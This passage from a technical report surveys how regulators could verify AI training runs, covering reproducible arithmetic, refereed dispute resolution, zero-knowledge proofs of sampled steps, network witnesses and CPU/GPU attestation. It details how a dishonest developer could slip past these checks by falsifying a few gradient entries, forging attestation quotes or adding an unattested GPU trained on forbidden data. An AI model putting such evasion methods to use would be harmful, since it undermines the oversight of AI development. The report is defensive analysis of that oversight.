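The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. Using the log made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Computing in 64 bits also takes longer, which the researchers list as a limitation.

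The compressed log took up about 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, or roughly 7.5 terabytes over the 100 epochs of training. The auditor used it to correct only about 25 values per step, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict which values will need correcting.

The log also gives the trainer a little freedom, because a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can find the values that could round either way and choose the combination of roundings it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work. An auditor could reduce the risk by following the log only when its own value is also near the point where rounding changes direction.

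### Fixing the order of every operation

RepOps removes the need for a log by making every machine add in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues developed it at Gensyn, a company that builds an open network for training models, and describe it in *Verde* (2025). The product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices contains a million separate sums of 1,000 terms each. RepOps lets the GPU work on many of these sums at once, but adds the terms within each sum from first to last. Large matrices have enough sums to keep the GPU fairly busy, but small ones leave much of it idle, and multiplying matrices of size 256 took about three times as long as usual.

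Arun and colleagues criticise the rounding log because it relies on errors always staying within the extra digits, which nothing guarantees. The first version of their own method supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per run, which rules out most large training runs.

*OPEN-1B* extended the method to 48 GPUs and 80,957 steps. The standard routines for combining gradients across GPUs choose an order to suit the network, so *OPEN-1B* replaced them with routines that always use the same order. A single computer can then replay a step by doing each GPU's share in turn and adding the gradients in that order. Reproducible 16-bit training was 12 times slower than ordinary training on eight GPUs. Using 8-bit integers for most matrix products cut the slowdown to 6.8 times on eight GPUs, and it was 5.2 times on 48. Hashing the full state took about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step.

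Integer sums don't round as long as the total fits in the space available, so the order of addition doesn't matter. CertiSum applies the same idea to a 4-bit floating-point format whose values have so few digits that the GPU's usual 32-bit total can often hold the exact sum. For each result, it checks with little computation whether the sum is certain to be exact, and if not, recomputes it exactly. This also helps across chip makers, whose chips round low-precision sums differently even when the order is the same. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and every bit of the training state matched.

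| Method | Model | Hardware | Training time compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 (23 and 117 million weights) | NVIDIA A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 1.2–1.4 times |
| RepOps, 32-bit | DistilBERT (66 million) | NVIDIA T4; A100 | 3.6 times; 4.1 times |
| RepOps, 32-bit | Llama-1B | NVIDIA T4; A100 | 4.7 times; 1.7 times |
| RepOps, 32-bit | Llama-8B, LoRA fine-tuning | NVIDIA A100 | 2.3 times |
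| RepOps, mostly 8-bit | Open-1B (1.6 billion) | 8 H100s; 48 H100s | 6.8 times; 5.2 times |
| CertiSum, 4-bit | Three models of 8 to 14 billion | AMD MI350X | 1.1–1.6 times |

The rows aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ. Open-1B looks worst partly because its baseline is well-optimised 16-bit training. The CertiSum figures are for larger batches and texts, and its overhead reached 77% on smaller ones.

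Exact arithmetic would also help the enclaves in GOAT and AFTUNE. If the GPU and the CPU enclave both used reproducible kernels, the enclave could check for identical results, and the developer would have no rounding tolerance to exploit. Whether this is worth a slowdown of several times depends on how much harm small, repeated changes can do, which nobody has measured well.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

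When honest results match exactly, a mismatch proves that at least one party is wrong but doesn't show which one. Verde finds out through refereed delegation, in which two or more parties run the same job. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds the first operation on which they disagree and checks only that operation.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,024 steps and an independent checker repeats the run, but their final hashes differ. The regulator acts as referee.

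1. Each party sends the regulator 32 hashes of its training state, one for every 32 steps. The hashes agree up to step 608 and differ at step 640.
2. Each party returns to its saved state from step 608, reruns the next 32 steps and sends a hash for each one. The hashes agree up to step 616 and differ at step 617.
3. Each party reruns step 617 and sends a hash for every operator in it, including those that compute the gradients and update the weights. The regulator checks that each list combines to give the hash that the party already sent for step 617, so neither can change its account. The lists first differ at operator 1,200, a matrix product.
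4. Both parties open their records for that operator. They agree on its inputs but not on its output.
5. The regulator obtains the input matrices, checks them against the agreed hashes and does the multiplication. If one entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8, the regulator gets 50 and rejects the party whose matrix says 51.

The two parties have each rerun 33 steps, about 3% of the job, and the regulator has done one multiplication. Halving the disputed stretch each time would also find step 617 but would take ten rounds of messages. Arun and colleagues prefer to send more hashes in fewer rounds because hashes are small.

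The records can differ in other ways. If the parties name different operations or connect them differently, the regulator checks the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, the regulator traces it to its source, which is either the agreed starting state of the step or the agreed output of an earlier operator. Neither case requires the regulator to compute anything large.

The earlier scheme of Srivastava and colleagues also searches a hash tree for the point where two runs diverge, but it stops at two neighbouring checkpoints, so a referee has to rerun the training between them. Narrowing the search to a single operator cuts the referee's work to about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

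### The honest party

Verde's guarantee depends on at least one honest party rerunning the job. That party can be outnumbered, because the referee checks the arithmetic instead of counting votes. But if the developer and every checker submit the same false result, there is no dispute, and the regulator never checks it. If they submit different false results, the regulator rejects all but one of them and still accepts a false result.

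The honest checker has to repeat the whole run, which at least doubles the total computation, so Choi and colleagues' objection to repeating every developer's training applies here too. A regulator could instead have the checker rerun a random sample of segments and use the dispute procedure on any mismatch, but then the guarantee would cover only the sample. The checker also needs the training data and weights, which the developer may refuse to share.

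An enclave might solve the second problem. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses enclaves this way for inference. An operator runs a model and publishes the encrypted request and answer. If somebody challenges the answer, a committee of verifiers reruns the request inside enclaves, which receive the decryption key only after proving that they run the approved software. Each verifier votes on whether its answer matches the operator's byte for byte. To get exact matches, the operator and verifiers must all use the same GPU type, driver version and library versions.

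Alves and colleagues write that one honest rerun is enough to detect fraud, but the original answer still stands if two thirds of the committee support it. Their security assumptions therefore include intact enclaves and honest verifiers holding at least two thirds of the money staked. Verde needs neither assumption, because its referee recomputes the disputed operator.

Verde doesn't use enclaves, so what follows is an analysis of how adding one would change it. If an enclave acts as the checker, the developer can keep its weights secret, but the regulator has to trust the enclave instead of a person. A compromised enclave can't get an honest developer convicted, because the regulator still checks the disputed operator. But it can confirm a dishonest developer's false result, so that no dispute begins. Adding a human checker, or an enclave from another vendor, would help, since any one checker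 can start a dispute. Speed is a more practical obstacle, because the enclave has to repeat the whole run and CPU enclaves are slow.

An enclave that acts as the referee has far less to compute, so a CPU would be fast enough. The regulator would want one only if the developer refused to reveal the disputed operator's inputs, which may include some of the model's weights. But a compromised referee could rule against an honest checker. Because each ruling takes so little compute, the regulator could request the same ruling from enclaves made by several vendors and investigate if they disagreed. The regulator would still need an honest checker to start the dispute.

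## Can zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps back up or replace trusted hardware?

A regulator who receives a zero-knowledge proof needs no honest checker, no copy of the weights and no chip vendor's signature. The obstacle is cost. Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. VeriLoRA works on language models, but only for LoRA fine-tuning. Its 249 seconds for one step of a 13-billion-parameter model is about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out. When they ran it themselves on a text of 2,048 tokens, the proof took 327 seconds and needed a GPU with more than 40 gigabytes of memory. (Wang also worked on VeriLoRA.)

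At 249 seconds a step, one GPU would need about 52 days to prove a run of 18,000 steps with only one example in each batch. Full training would take longer to prove. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so VeriLoRA can commit to them once, which takes between 156 and 554 seconds, and reuse the commitment at every step. Full training changes every weight at every step, so the prover would need a new commitment each time.

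Liang and colleagues' method tests the finished model instead of the training steps. The developer commits to the final weights, the regulator picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on the length of training. A regulator could use the method to look for signs that the model had memorised a particular exploit text. But the proof doesn't cover how the developer produced the weights.

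### Proving a sample

VeriML and zkMLaaS, two earlier systems that Balan and colleagues describe, proved only randomly chosen parts of a training run. With VeriLoRA, proving 300 of the 18,000 steps would take one GPU about 21 hours, instead of 52 days for all of them. That is probably fast enough to serve as a backup for a small LoRA job inside an enclave.

Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so VeriLoRA and the other provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values. The proved step therefore differs slightly from the floating-point step that the GPU ran, and its result won't match a hash in the training record. The developer would have to train in the prover's arithmetic from the start, or the regulator would have to accept a tolerance.

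Most analysts have considered proofs hopeless for pretraining. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* concluded in 2023 that proofs couldn't handle long runs of billion-parameter models. A later estimate put their cost at about 500,000 times that of training (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025, cited in Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026). The 2026 paper proposes a design that it estimates would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. The design is intended for pretraining models such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but nobody has built it yet.

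### What the developer records

The developer begins by writing a training specification, a machine-readable description of one complete step. It lists every operation in every layer, the number formats, the order of additions, the random seeds and the rule for choosing each batch. Before training, the developer publishes

h = H(H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(W₀)),

where H is a hash function, R gives the root of a hash tree, W₀ is the starting weights and ‖ joins the pieces together. The specification itself stays private, because it would reveal the model's architecture. The program that checks it is public and works for any model.

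A regulator gains little from knowing that a developer followed a secret specification, so the developer also commits to public claims, such as a maximum number of operations for the whole run. The later proofs show that the specification satisfies these claims. The claims are meant for rules like the EU AI Act's threshold of about 10²⁵ operations.

The first proof comes before the run. The regulator picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that step. This ties the published hash to an actual computation.

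During training, the GPUs compute hash-tree roots for six arrays in each layer, including its input and output, and the developer adds the roots to a public hash chain. A model with 126 layers produces 756 roots per step. Meanwhile, a witness on the network hashes the data the servers send one another.

Before training, the regulator chooses a secret random seed that determines which steps are sampled, and publishes a commitment to the seed so that it can't change the choice later. After training, the regulator signs the last link of the chain and then reveals the seed, so the developer can't learn the choice early.

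### One challenge from start to finish

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate a challenge with a model of two layers, one on each of two servers. With made-up numbers, it goes like this:

1. The seed selects a training step, server 1, and the entry in row 5, column 8 of the first layer's output.
2. The developer loads the weights it stored for that step and reruns the step on its own GPUs. The rerun has to reproduce every bit of the original, or the values won't match the published roots.
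3. The developer gives the zkVM the values for the chosen entry. The input row is (1, 2), the column of weights is (3, 4) and the recorded output is 11.
4. The zkVM checks the input row against the root for the layer's input, and the column against the root for the weights.
5. It computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, rounding exactly as the GPU would, and checks that the recorded output has 11 in row 5, column 8.
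6. It applies the activation function, which in this model replaces negative numbers with zero, and checks the result, still 11, against its own root.
7. It works out where the 11 should appear in the message from server 1 to server 2, and checks those bytes against the witness's root.
8. It produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which the regulator can check in milliseconds without seeing the weights, the data or the specification.

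If the developer had recorded 12 as the output, the multiplication in step 5 would have exposed the wrong value. If it had recorded 11 but sent 12 to the other server, the comparison in step 7 would have failed.

The zkVM checks values that the GPUs have already computed and never reruns the training step. It uses circuits for 16-bit BF16 and 32-bit FP32, the two number formats that GPUs commonly combine in training. The circuits reproduce the rounding rules, so the proof applies to the GPU's actual arithmetic. However, each type of GPU adds and rounds differently, so for now engineers would have to write a separate circuit for each.

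### Why the zkVM checks single entries

The computing time needed for a proof depends on the number of constraints, the small equations into which the proof system breaks a computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition takes 90 constraints. An entry in a typical matrix product of Llama 3.1 405B needs 16,384 of these operations, or about 1.5 million constraints. Proving every entry of every matrix product in one training step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. If each GPU handles a million constraints per second, as they assume, 1,024 GPUs would need about 174 years.

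GOAT's shortcut, Freivalds' check, doesn't help here because it adds numbers in a different order from the GPU, so correct results would fail an exact comparison. The zkVM instead checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product and 500 of each attention output, which takes more computation to check. Checking only these entries reduces the estimate to seven hours.

If 1% of a product's entries are false, the probability that 4,605 checks miss them all is about 10⁻²⁰. Smaller changes are much harder to find. The gradient for one large weight matrix has 268 million entries, and if the developer falsifies 1,000 of them, the checks include a false one less than 2% of the time. The developer can then compute the rest of the step correctly from the false gradient. Limiting how far each weight may move, as in GOAT, would make such a change less useful.

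### How many steps can the regulator afford to check?

The researchers suggest the following mix of challenges for a 100,000-step training run with a $100 million budget. All costs are estimates.

| What the proof covers | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
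| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget, but the challenges give little protection against a careful developer. If the developer falsified one matrix product in 1% of the steps, most of the cheap challenges would check correct products, because each step has about 2,600 products. If the regulator chose all the challenges at random, the whole mix would have only about a 17% chance of covering a false product.

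The paper's security analysis gives a much better figure, a 0.004% chance of missing false steps that make up 1% of the run, if the regulator samples 1,000 steps. To catch a change confined to one product, the regulator would need proofs covering each sampled step in full, which would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. Even then, it would have only a 1% chance of catching a single false step. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say the scheme can detect false steps but doesn't guarantee that it will.

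The scheme is much better at catching a developer who understates how much computation it used, and the researchers want to check claims about computation first. If the model were larger than declared, the shapes of its weight matrices wouldn't match the specification. Extra steps would produce extra traffic for the witness to count. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the batches would contain undeclared examples, and seven random checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one such batch. The researchers estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

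### Why the proofs need a witness

Without the witness, all the evidence about the run comes from the developer. The developer could carry out a permitted run on other machines and record it perfectly while the declared cluster trained a forbidden model. Every proof would be valid, because the recorded computation would be correct. The witness ties the record to the traffic between particular machines at a particular time.

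Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two kinds of witness. One is a physical tap that the regulator owns and installs on the cables between servers. It copies the traffic without altering it and hashes the copy. The other is an attested network card, which has its own processor and signs its hashes with a key built into the device. Many clusters already have suitable cards, so the researchers would start with those and move to taps later. They consider the cards more vulnerable to firmware and supply-chain tampering, and say that any scheme meant to withstand well-resourced adversaries needs taps.

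Whether the proofs replace trusted hardware depends largely on the choice of witness. If the witness is a card, the regulator still has to trust a chip vendor's keys and firmware, as it would with an enclave. A tap removes the need for the vendor's signature, but the regulator has to trust the people who build, install and guard the taps, and someone must make sure no cable bypasses them. The security analysis also assumes that the developer hasn't compromised the witness.

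Both devices need more development. A tap would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, while NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card hashes about 80. The researchers list an open, verified tap design as an unsolved problem. Xia and colleagues found no published design in which a network card hashes a model's arrays as they pass through. Matching the traffic to those arrays is also difficult. NCCL, the NVIDIA software that moves data between GPUs, arranges the data differently depending on its settings and often sends partial sums instead of the values in the developer's record. The two-server example avoids this problem because the first server sends its output unchanged.

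### What the witness can't see

GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection that bypasses the network. Large runs often split each layer among the GPUs in a server, and neither witness can observe the resulting traffic. A run that fits on one server might send nothing past either witness.

Baker and colleagues consider taps on individual chips very difficult. Taps between servers are more practical, partly because they handle about 100 gigabytes per second rather than terabytes, but they reveal less about the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that enclaves on the GPUs could hash the NVLink traffic. The regulator would then have to trust the GPU vendor for everything the tap doesn't capture. NVIDIA's current enclaves don't provide the necessary interface or speed.

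A regulator could also keep the witness but drop the proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes capturing evidence from the data centre and repeating the computation on several machines with different trusted computing bases. This avoids the computational overhead of proving, but the regulator has to trust that the machines don't share a flaw, and the machines need access to the developer's secrets.

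### What the estimates leave out

The 2% to 10% covers only the developer's extra work during training, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimate of 500,000 times. The proofs require additional computation, which is small only because the regulator leaves nearly all the arithmetic unproved.

Most of the 2% to 10% comes from making the GPUs repeat their results exactly. The researchers measured this part at 1.6% to 8.2% on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using eight H100 GPUs, and estimated the rest. The measurements don't include splitting a layer among several GPUs. The researchers think this could add another 6% to 10%, although the GPUs may be able to hide much of the delay by computing while they wait.

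Storage may also cost more than they suggest. They allow 81 terabytes for the weights from the last 100 steps, which is less than two minutes of training at their typical speed of one step per second. If any step could be challenged after the run, the developer would have to keep about 81 petabytes of weights or recreate them from checkpoints. Neither figure includes the optimiser state, which the zkVM needs in order to check an update.

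The seven-hour estimate for a whole step also assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Large runs use millions of tokens per step, and each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. Checking fewer entries doesn't shorten those sums, so proving a step of a large run could take far longer.

Hardware errors could make honest developers fail some checks. The researchers expect roughly 100 to 1,000 undetected errors in a run of this size. A rerun won't reproduce such an error, so the developer can't answer a challenge about that step. If the regulator sampled 1% of the steps, an honest developer could expect to fail between one and ten times. This would also let a dishonest developer blame hardware errors for its false steps.

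The researchers think a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, in which training computes its gradients, in the GPU's own number formats. Nobody has done this even for a model with a million weights, and the researchers say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A funding application by one of the three researchers, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, seems to give a fairer summary of the current position than the paper's title does. In it, the researcher says the most likely failure is finding only secure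 protocols that cost too much, or affordable ones that attackers can defeat.

### Spot-checking an enclave's answers

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, a design for inference by Chan and colleagues, keeps the trusted hardware and uses sampled proofs as a backup. This design is closer to what a regulator could use soon, because the enclave does the routine work and the proofs only have to deter forgery.

Chan and colleagues didn't test whether the sampled proofs would catch an operator with a stolen signing key, so their results don't show how well the backup works. Their main security experiment tested a rival scheme in which a small model scores the quality of answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to score highly under this scheme got 0.89, almost the same as an honest 70-billion-parameter model at 0.91, although people rated the smaller model's answers much lower. Chan and colleagues argue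 that their own design would prevent an operator from substituting a smaller model in this way.

The simulated performance figures rely on NVIDIA's numbers for the enclave's overhead. With a 1% checking rate, the average answer took 0.8 seconds, but a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took more than 1,200 seconds. By the paper's own formula, proving 1% of answers should add 12 seconds to the average. If an unproved answer takes half a second, an average of 0.8 seconds means the operator proves only about one answer in 4,000. The reported cost of $0.07 per answer also leaves out the proofs. Chan and colleagues put the cost of checking one proof on the blockchain at $45, so checking 1% of answers would add an average of $0.45 per answer.

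The quote also has a gap, because it contains the program's measurement and hashes of the question and answer but no hash of the weights. An operator could load a cheaper model into the approved program unless the program itself checks the weights. A regulator who adapted this design to training would need the enclave to sign commitments to the weights before and after every step. Otherwise the developer could answer a challenge with a valid proof about a different model.

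## What does a joint attestation of a CPU and a GPU bind together?

GOAT and AFTUNE assume that the GPU may return false results, so an enclave rechecks some of its work. NVIDIA's newer GPUs, starting with the H100, have their own enclave. A developer can train inside one and give the regulator signed evidence about the hardware instead of relying on rechecks. But the CPU and GPU each produce separate evidence, and the regulator needs to know that both pieces concern the same training run. Composite attestation is a single appraisal that covers both.

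### Why the GPU needs a CPU enclave

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100. They explain that the GPU's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU isolates from the rest of the server using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The virtual machine holds the training program and the data before they reach the GPU. It also configures the GPU and sends it commands, so anyone who controls the virtual machine controls the training.

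The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, but not the training program. It also doesn't establish that the driver, the software the virtual machine uses to operate the GPU, is genuine. According to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security company CENSUS, a malicious driver could interfere with the encryption between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's measurement therefore has to cover the driver.

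A GPU that trains a forbidden model can produce the same report as one that trains a permitted model. Of the five claims in a training attestation, those about code and data depend on the CPU's evidence. The GPU's evidence supports the claim that every step is correct, because it shows that a genuine chip with approved firmware was available to do the arithmetic.

### The evidence

Suppose the developer trains in a TDX virtual machine with one H100, and the regulator sends a nonce (a fresh random number). The evidence then consists of the following.

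1. **The CPU quote.** The virtual machine puts the nonce and a hash of its public key in a 64-byte field. The processor adds measurements of Intel's TDX software, the virtual machine's initial firmware and the software that loaded as it started. A separate Intel enclave signs the result with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. On an AMD machine, the security processor signs an equivalent report.
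2. **The GPU's certificates.** Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret identity key fused into the chip. At start-up, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a key for signing reports. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case the driver supplies a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.
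3. **The GPU report.** This contains the nonce, the firmware and driver versions, and 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and settings.
4. **The reference values.** NVIDIA publishes signed lists of the hashes that each version should produce. The verifier compares them with the report and rejects the GPU if they differ.
5. **The secure session.** The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive 44 keys from it on an H100. Data then passes between the chips through ordinary memory, in encrypted form.

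Gu and colleagues found that the session leaves certain command headers and completion signals unprotected. Someone who controls the server could alter them to reorder, repeat or omit some of the driver's commands to the GPU's control processor. The researchers describe this as a partial loss of integrity and reported it to NVIDIA. They didn't show that it could change the result of a training run, and they couldn't inspect the closed-source software that sends the training calculations to the GPU.

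### Three ways to combine the reports

The regulator can appraise the two reports separately and connect them itself. CENSUS did this on Google Cloud, using a TDX virtual machine with an H100. The virtual machine created a certificate for encrypted connections and put its hash in the CPU quote. The client checked the quote, opened a connection that used the same certificate, and received NVIDIA's verdict on the GPU over that connection. The client therefore knew the verdict came from the virtual machine described in the quote. It still had to trust the software there to request the report from the right GPU with a fresh nonce.

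Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service, does more of this work. As Intel (2026) describes it, the virtual machine sends the CPU and GPU evidence in one request, which can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the CPU quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's own service. NVIDIA returns a signed result, and Intel checks the signature and puts the result in a token that Intel signs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. A customer can run NVIDIA's checking software locally instead, but that software still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

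The third approach is a common format for the result. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose one for TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The writers, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but it is still a work in progress. Under the July 2026 version, a customer should release secrets only if the verifier has found every part trustworthy and connected to the others.

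| Method | Who checks the GPU report | Who signs the result | What connects the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate appraisal | NVIDIA's service, or the regulator using NVIDIA's reference values | Each verifier signs its own result | A certificate hash in the CPU quote, and the approved software |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA's service, or NVIDIA's software running locally | Intel, with NVIDIA's result inside | A single request |
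| IETF draft | NVIDIA's verifier | Whichever verifier issues the token | An optional statement that all parts are bound together |

A common format would help a regulator that receives tokens from several verifiers. The draft defines an optional field for whether the parts belong together, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown", but it doesn't explain how a verifier should establish this. A regulator should probably require the value "true" and ask each verifier how it decides.

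### What the combined token asserts

A token in the draft format can contain these assertions:

- The CPU is a genuine Intel processor with a stated security version.
- The virtual machine started with software that has these hashes, and its debugging mode is off.
- The virtual machine supplied these 64 bytes for the CPU quote.
- Each GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device of a stated model, and its firmware has been compared with NVIDIA's reference values.
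- Each device certificate has a stated status. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* gives the options as valid, expired, invalid and revoked.
- All the parts are, or are not, bound to one another.

The token also contains an overall verdict, but the regulator should read the details too. In the draft's sample token, every part has the favourable status "affirming", even though the CPU's security version is marked "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories listed, and the reference values for some GPU components are missing. The sample is only an illustration, but it shows that the format allows a favourable verdict alongside details that a regulator might consider disqualifying.

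The verdict can also depend on the cloud company. The section on the virtual machine includes a verdict, defined by Microsoft, on whether the machine meets Azure's requirements. CENSUS advises clients to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on a service's verdict, though they can't always do so. In April 2025, CENSUS could rebuild Intel's quote-signing enclave from source code and obtain the same hash, but Intel offered no way to do this for the TDX software.

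None of these assertions covers the dataset, the weights or the number of training steps. The regulator still needs the enclave's signed hash chain for those, and the 64-byte field links the chain's signing key to the quote.

A token describes the hardware only as it was when the evidence was collected. The draft's sample token is valid for eight hours, while a large run lasts for weeks. The draft also assumes that nobody adds or replaces a GPU after the virtual machine starts. If the developer replaces a failed GPU, the regulator needs a new attestation, and the transcript should record the step at which the change took effect.

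### A genuine report from a different computer

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that the connection between the CPU and GPU attestations could fail completely. They extracted an Intel attestation key, which let them forge CPU quotes, and then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Their workloads passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any enclave protection.

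The borrowed report was genuine, so checking its signature and firmware hashes more carefully wouldn't have helped. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article about the research, explains that the attack works because the GPU's report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine. A nonce shows that the report is recent, but not that the GPU is in the right server.

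With an honest CPU enclave, the approved software connects the CPU to the GPU by setting up the session and collecting the GPU's report itself. With a forged CPU quote, a developer could claim that this software is running when it isn't. The developer could then give the regulator a token that shows an approved program and a healthy GPU, and looks the same as one from an honest run, while training on exploit texts with other code and other machines.

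The CPU vendor's failure therefore also undermines the GPU vendor's evidence, even if NVIDIA's keys are still secret. Intel (2025) responded to the research that it still considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its protections. When the developer owns the data centre, this excludes one of the main threats a regulator faces.

The current generation of hardware doesn't seem to close the gap. Intel's June 2026 documentation includes a sample result for Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation. The sample result identifies each GPU but has no field for the virtual machine that the GPU serves. The GPU section of the July 2026 IETF draft has no such field either.

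A feature called Trusted I/O could strengthen the connection. The CPU's trusted software would check a GPU and admit it to a particular virtual machine, and the GPU could then access that machine's private memory directly. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver didn't support this on Hopper or Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a later driver, but the GPUs still exchanged data through ordinary memory. Linux gained initial support for parts of Trusted I/O in February 2026. Red Hat (2026) lists NVIDIA's Rubin generation as a future platform for confidential computing.

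Trusted I/O would reduce the dependence on the driver, but it probably wouldn't stop someone with a stolen CPU key, because they could also forge the CPU's report of which GPU it had admitted.

Adding the virtual machine's public key to the GPU report would stop a developer from reusing a report that someone else's GPU had made for another virtual machine. But a developer with its own GPU could still run dishonest software and have the GPU sign a report containing that software's key, because the GPU can't check whether the program giving it instructions is the one the regulator approved.

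### From one GPU to a whole cluster

Large models need many GPUs, which constantly exchange activations and gradients. Attesting each GPU doesn't protect the data that travels between them.

| Link | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU enclave to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU in one server, over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Server to server | Depends on the software in the enclaves | Depends on the software in the enclaves |

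Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper to keep it fast. They warn that an attacker who intercepts this traffic may be able to read or alter it. Eight H100s could therefore produce eight valid reports even if someone had changed the gradients sent between GPUs.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink, which slows training moderately. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, trained models of about 41 and 43 billion weights on eight B200 GPUs. In a common 16-bit format, training was 10% to 13% slower than on the same server without confidential computing. They attribute all the slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. They measured only speed and assumed the system was secure.

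The IETF draft does not yet cover this use, because it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. Ordinary training on eight GPUs violates that assumption at every step, even on Blackwell. Intel's token can list all eight GPUs as healthy, but this does not establish that they exchanged data only with one another.

The software inside the virtual machines has to encrypt traffic between servers. It also has to check the attestation of the machine at the other end, because encryption doesn't help if that machine is untrustworthy. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead of communication between servers, which they expect to be a harder problem. A run on 10,000 GPUs would use about 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, so the regulator would need at least 1,250 tokens and a way to check that none were missing.

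### What one unattested member can do

In the simplest form of distributed training, each GPU computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and the cluster averages the results. Suppose seven attested GPUs each report a gradient of 1 for some weight. The honest average is close to 1. If an eighth, unattested GPU reports −15, the average becomes

(7 × 1 − 15) / 8 = −1,

and the weight moves in the opposite direction. A member that knows what the others will report can set the average to anything it likes. As the attack on GOAT's last update shows, control of a single unclipped gradient is enough to replace the whole model.

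Clipping each member's gradient before averaging would limit the damage. With a limit of 2, the eighth GPU could report no less than −2, and the average would fall only to 0.625. But clusters often combine gradients in stages, so a GPU may receive a partial sum instead of each member's gradient. The training program would therefore have to clip the gradients before the first addition, on machines the regulator trusts.

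The unattested member could also follow the training procedure exactly but use exploit texts instead of its share of the approved data. If its gradients looked normal, the attested members would include them in the average and correctly record the resulting weights. The regulator would then have a valid hash chain for a model trained partly on forbidden data. Attesting 99.9% of the GPUs therefore doesn't show that the model was trained only on approved data, because every GPU's contribution affects the final weights.

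The approved program can enforce full coverage by refusing to exchange data with any machine that lacks a valid attestation. It can include the list of members in the opening value of the hash chain and add a link whenever the list changes. The regulator could then rely on the enclaves to check one another. However, a developer could admit a dishonest machine to the cluster by forging just one server's quote.

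In composite attestation, each check covers a different part. The regulator must trust Intel or AMD for the code and data, NVIDIA for the arithmetic, and any outside verifier to report both results honestly. A regulator that doubts NVIDIA can add rechecks like GOAT's, but those also depend on the CPU enclave.

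## Does a second vendor or a data-centre signature protect against a broken chip?

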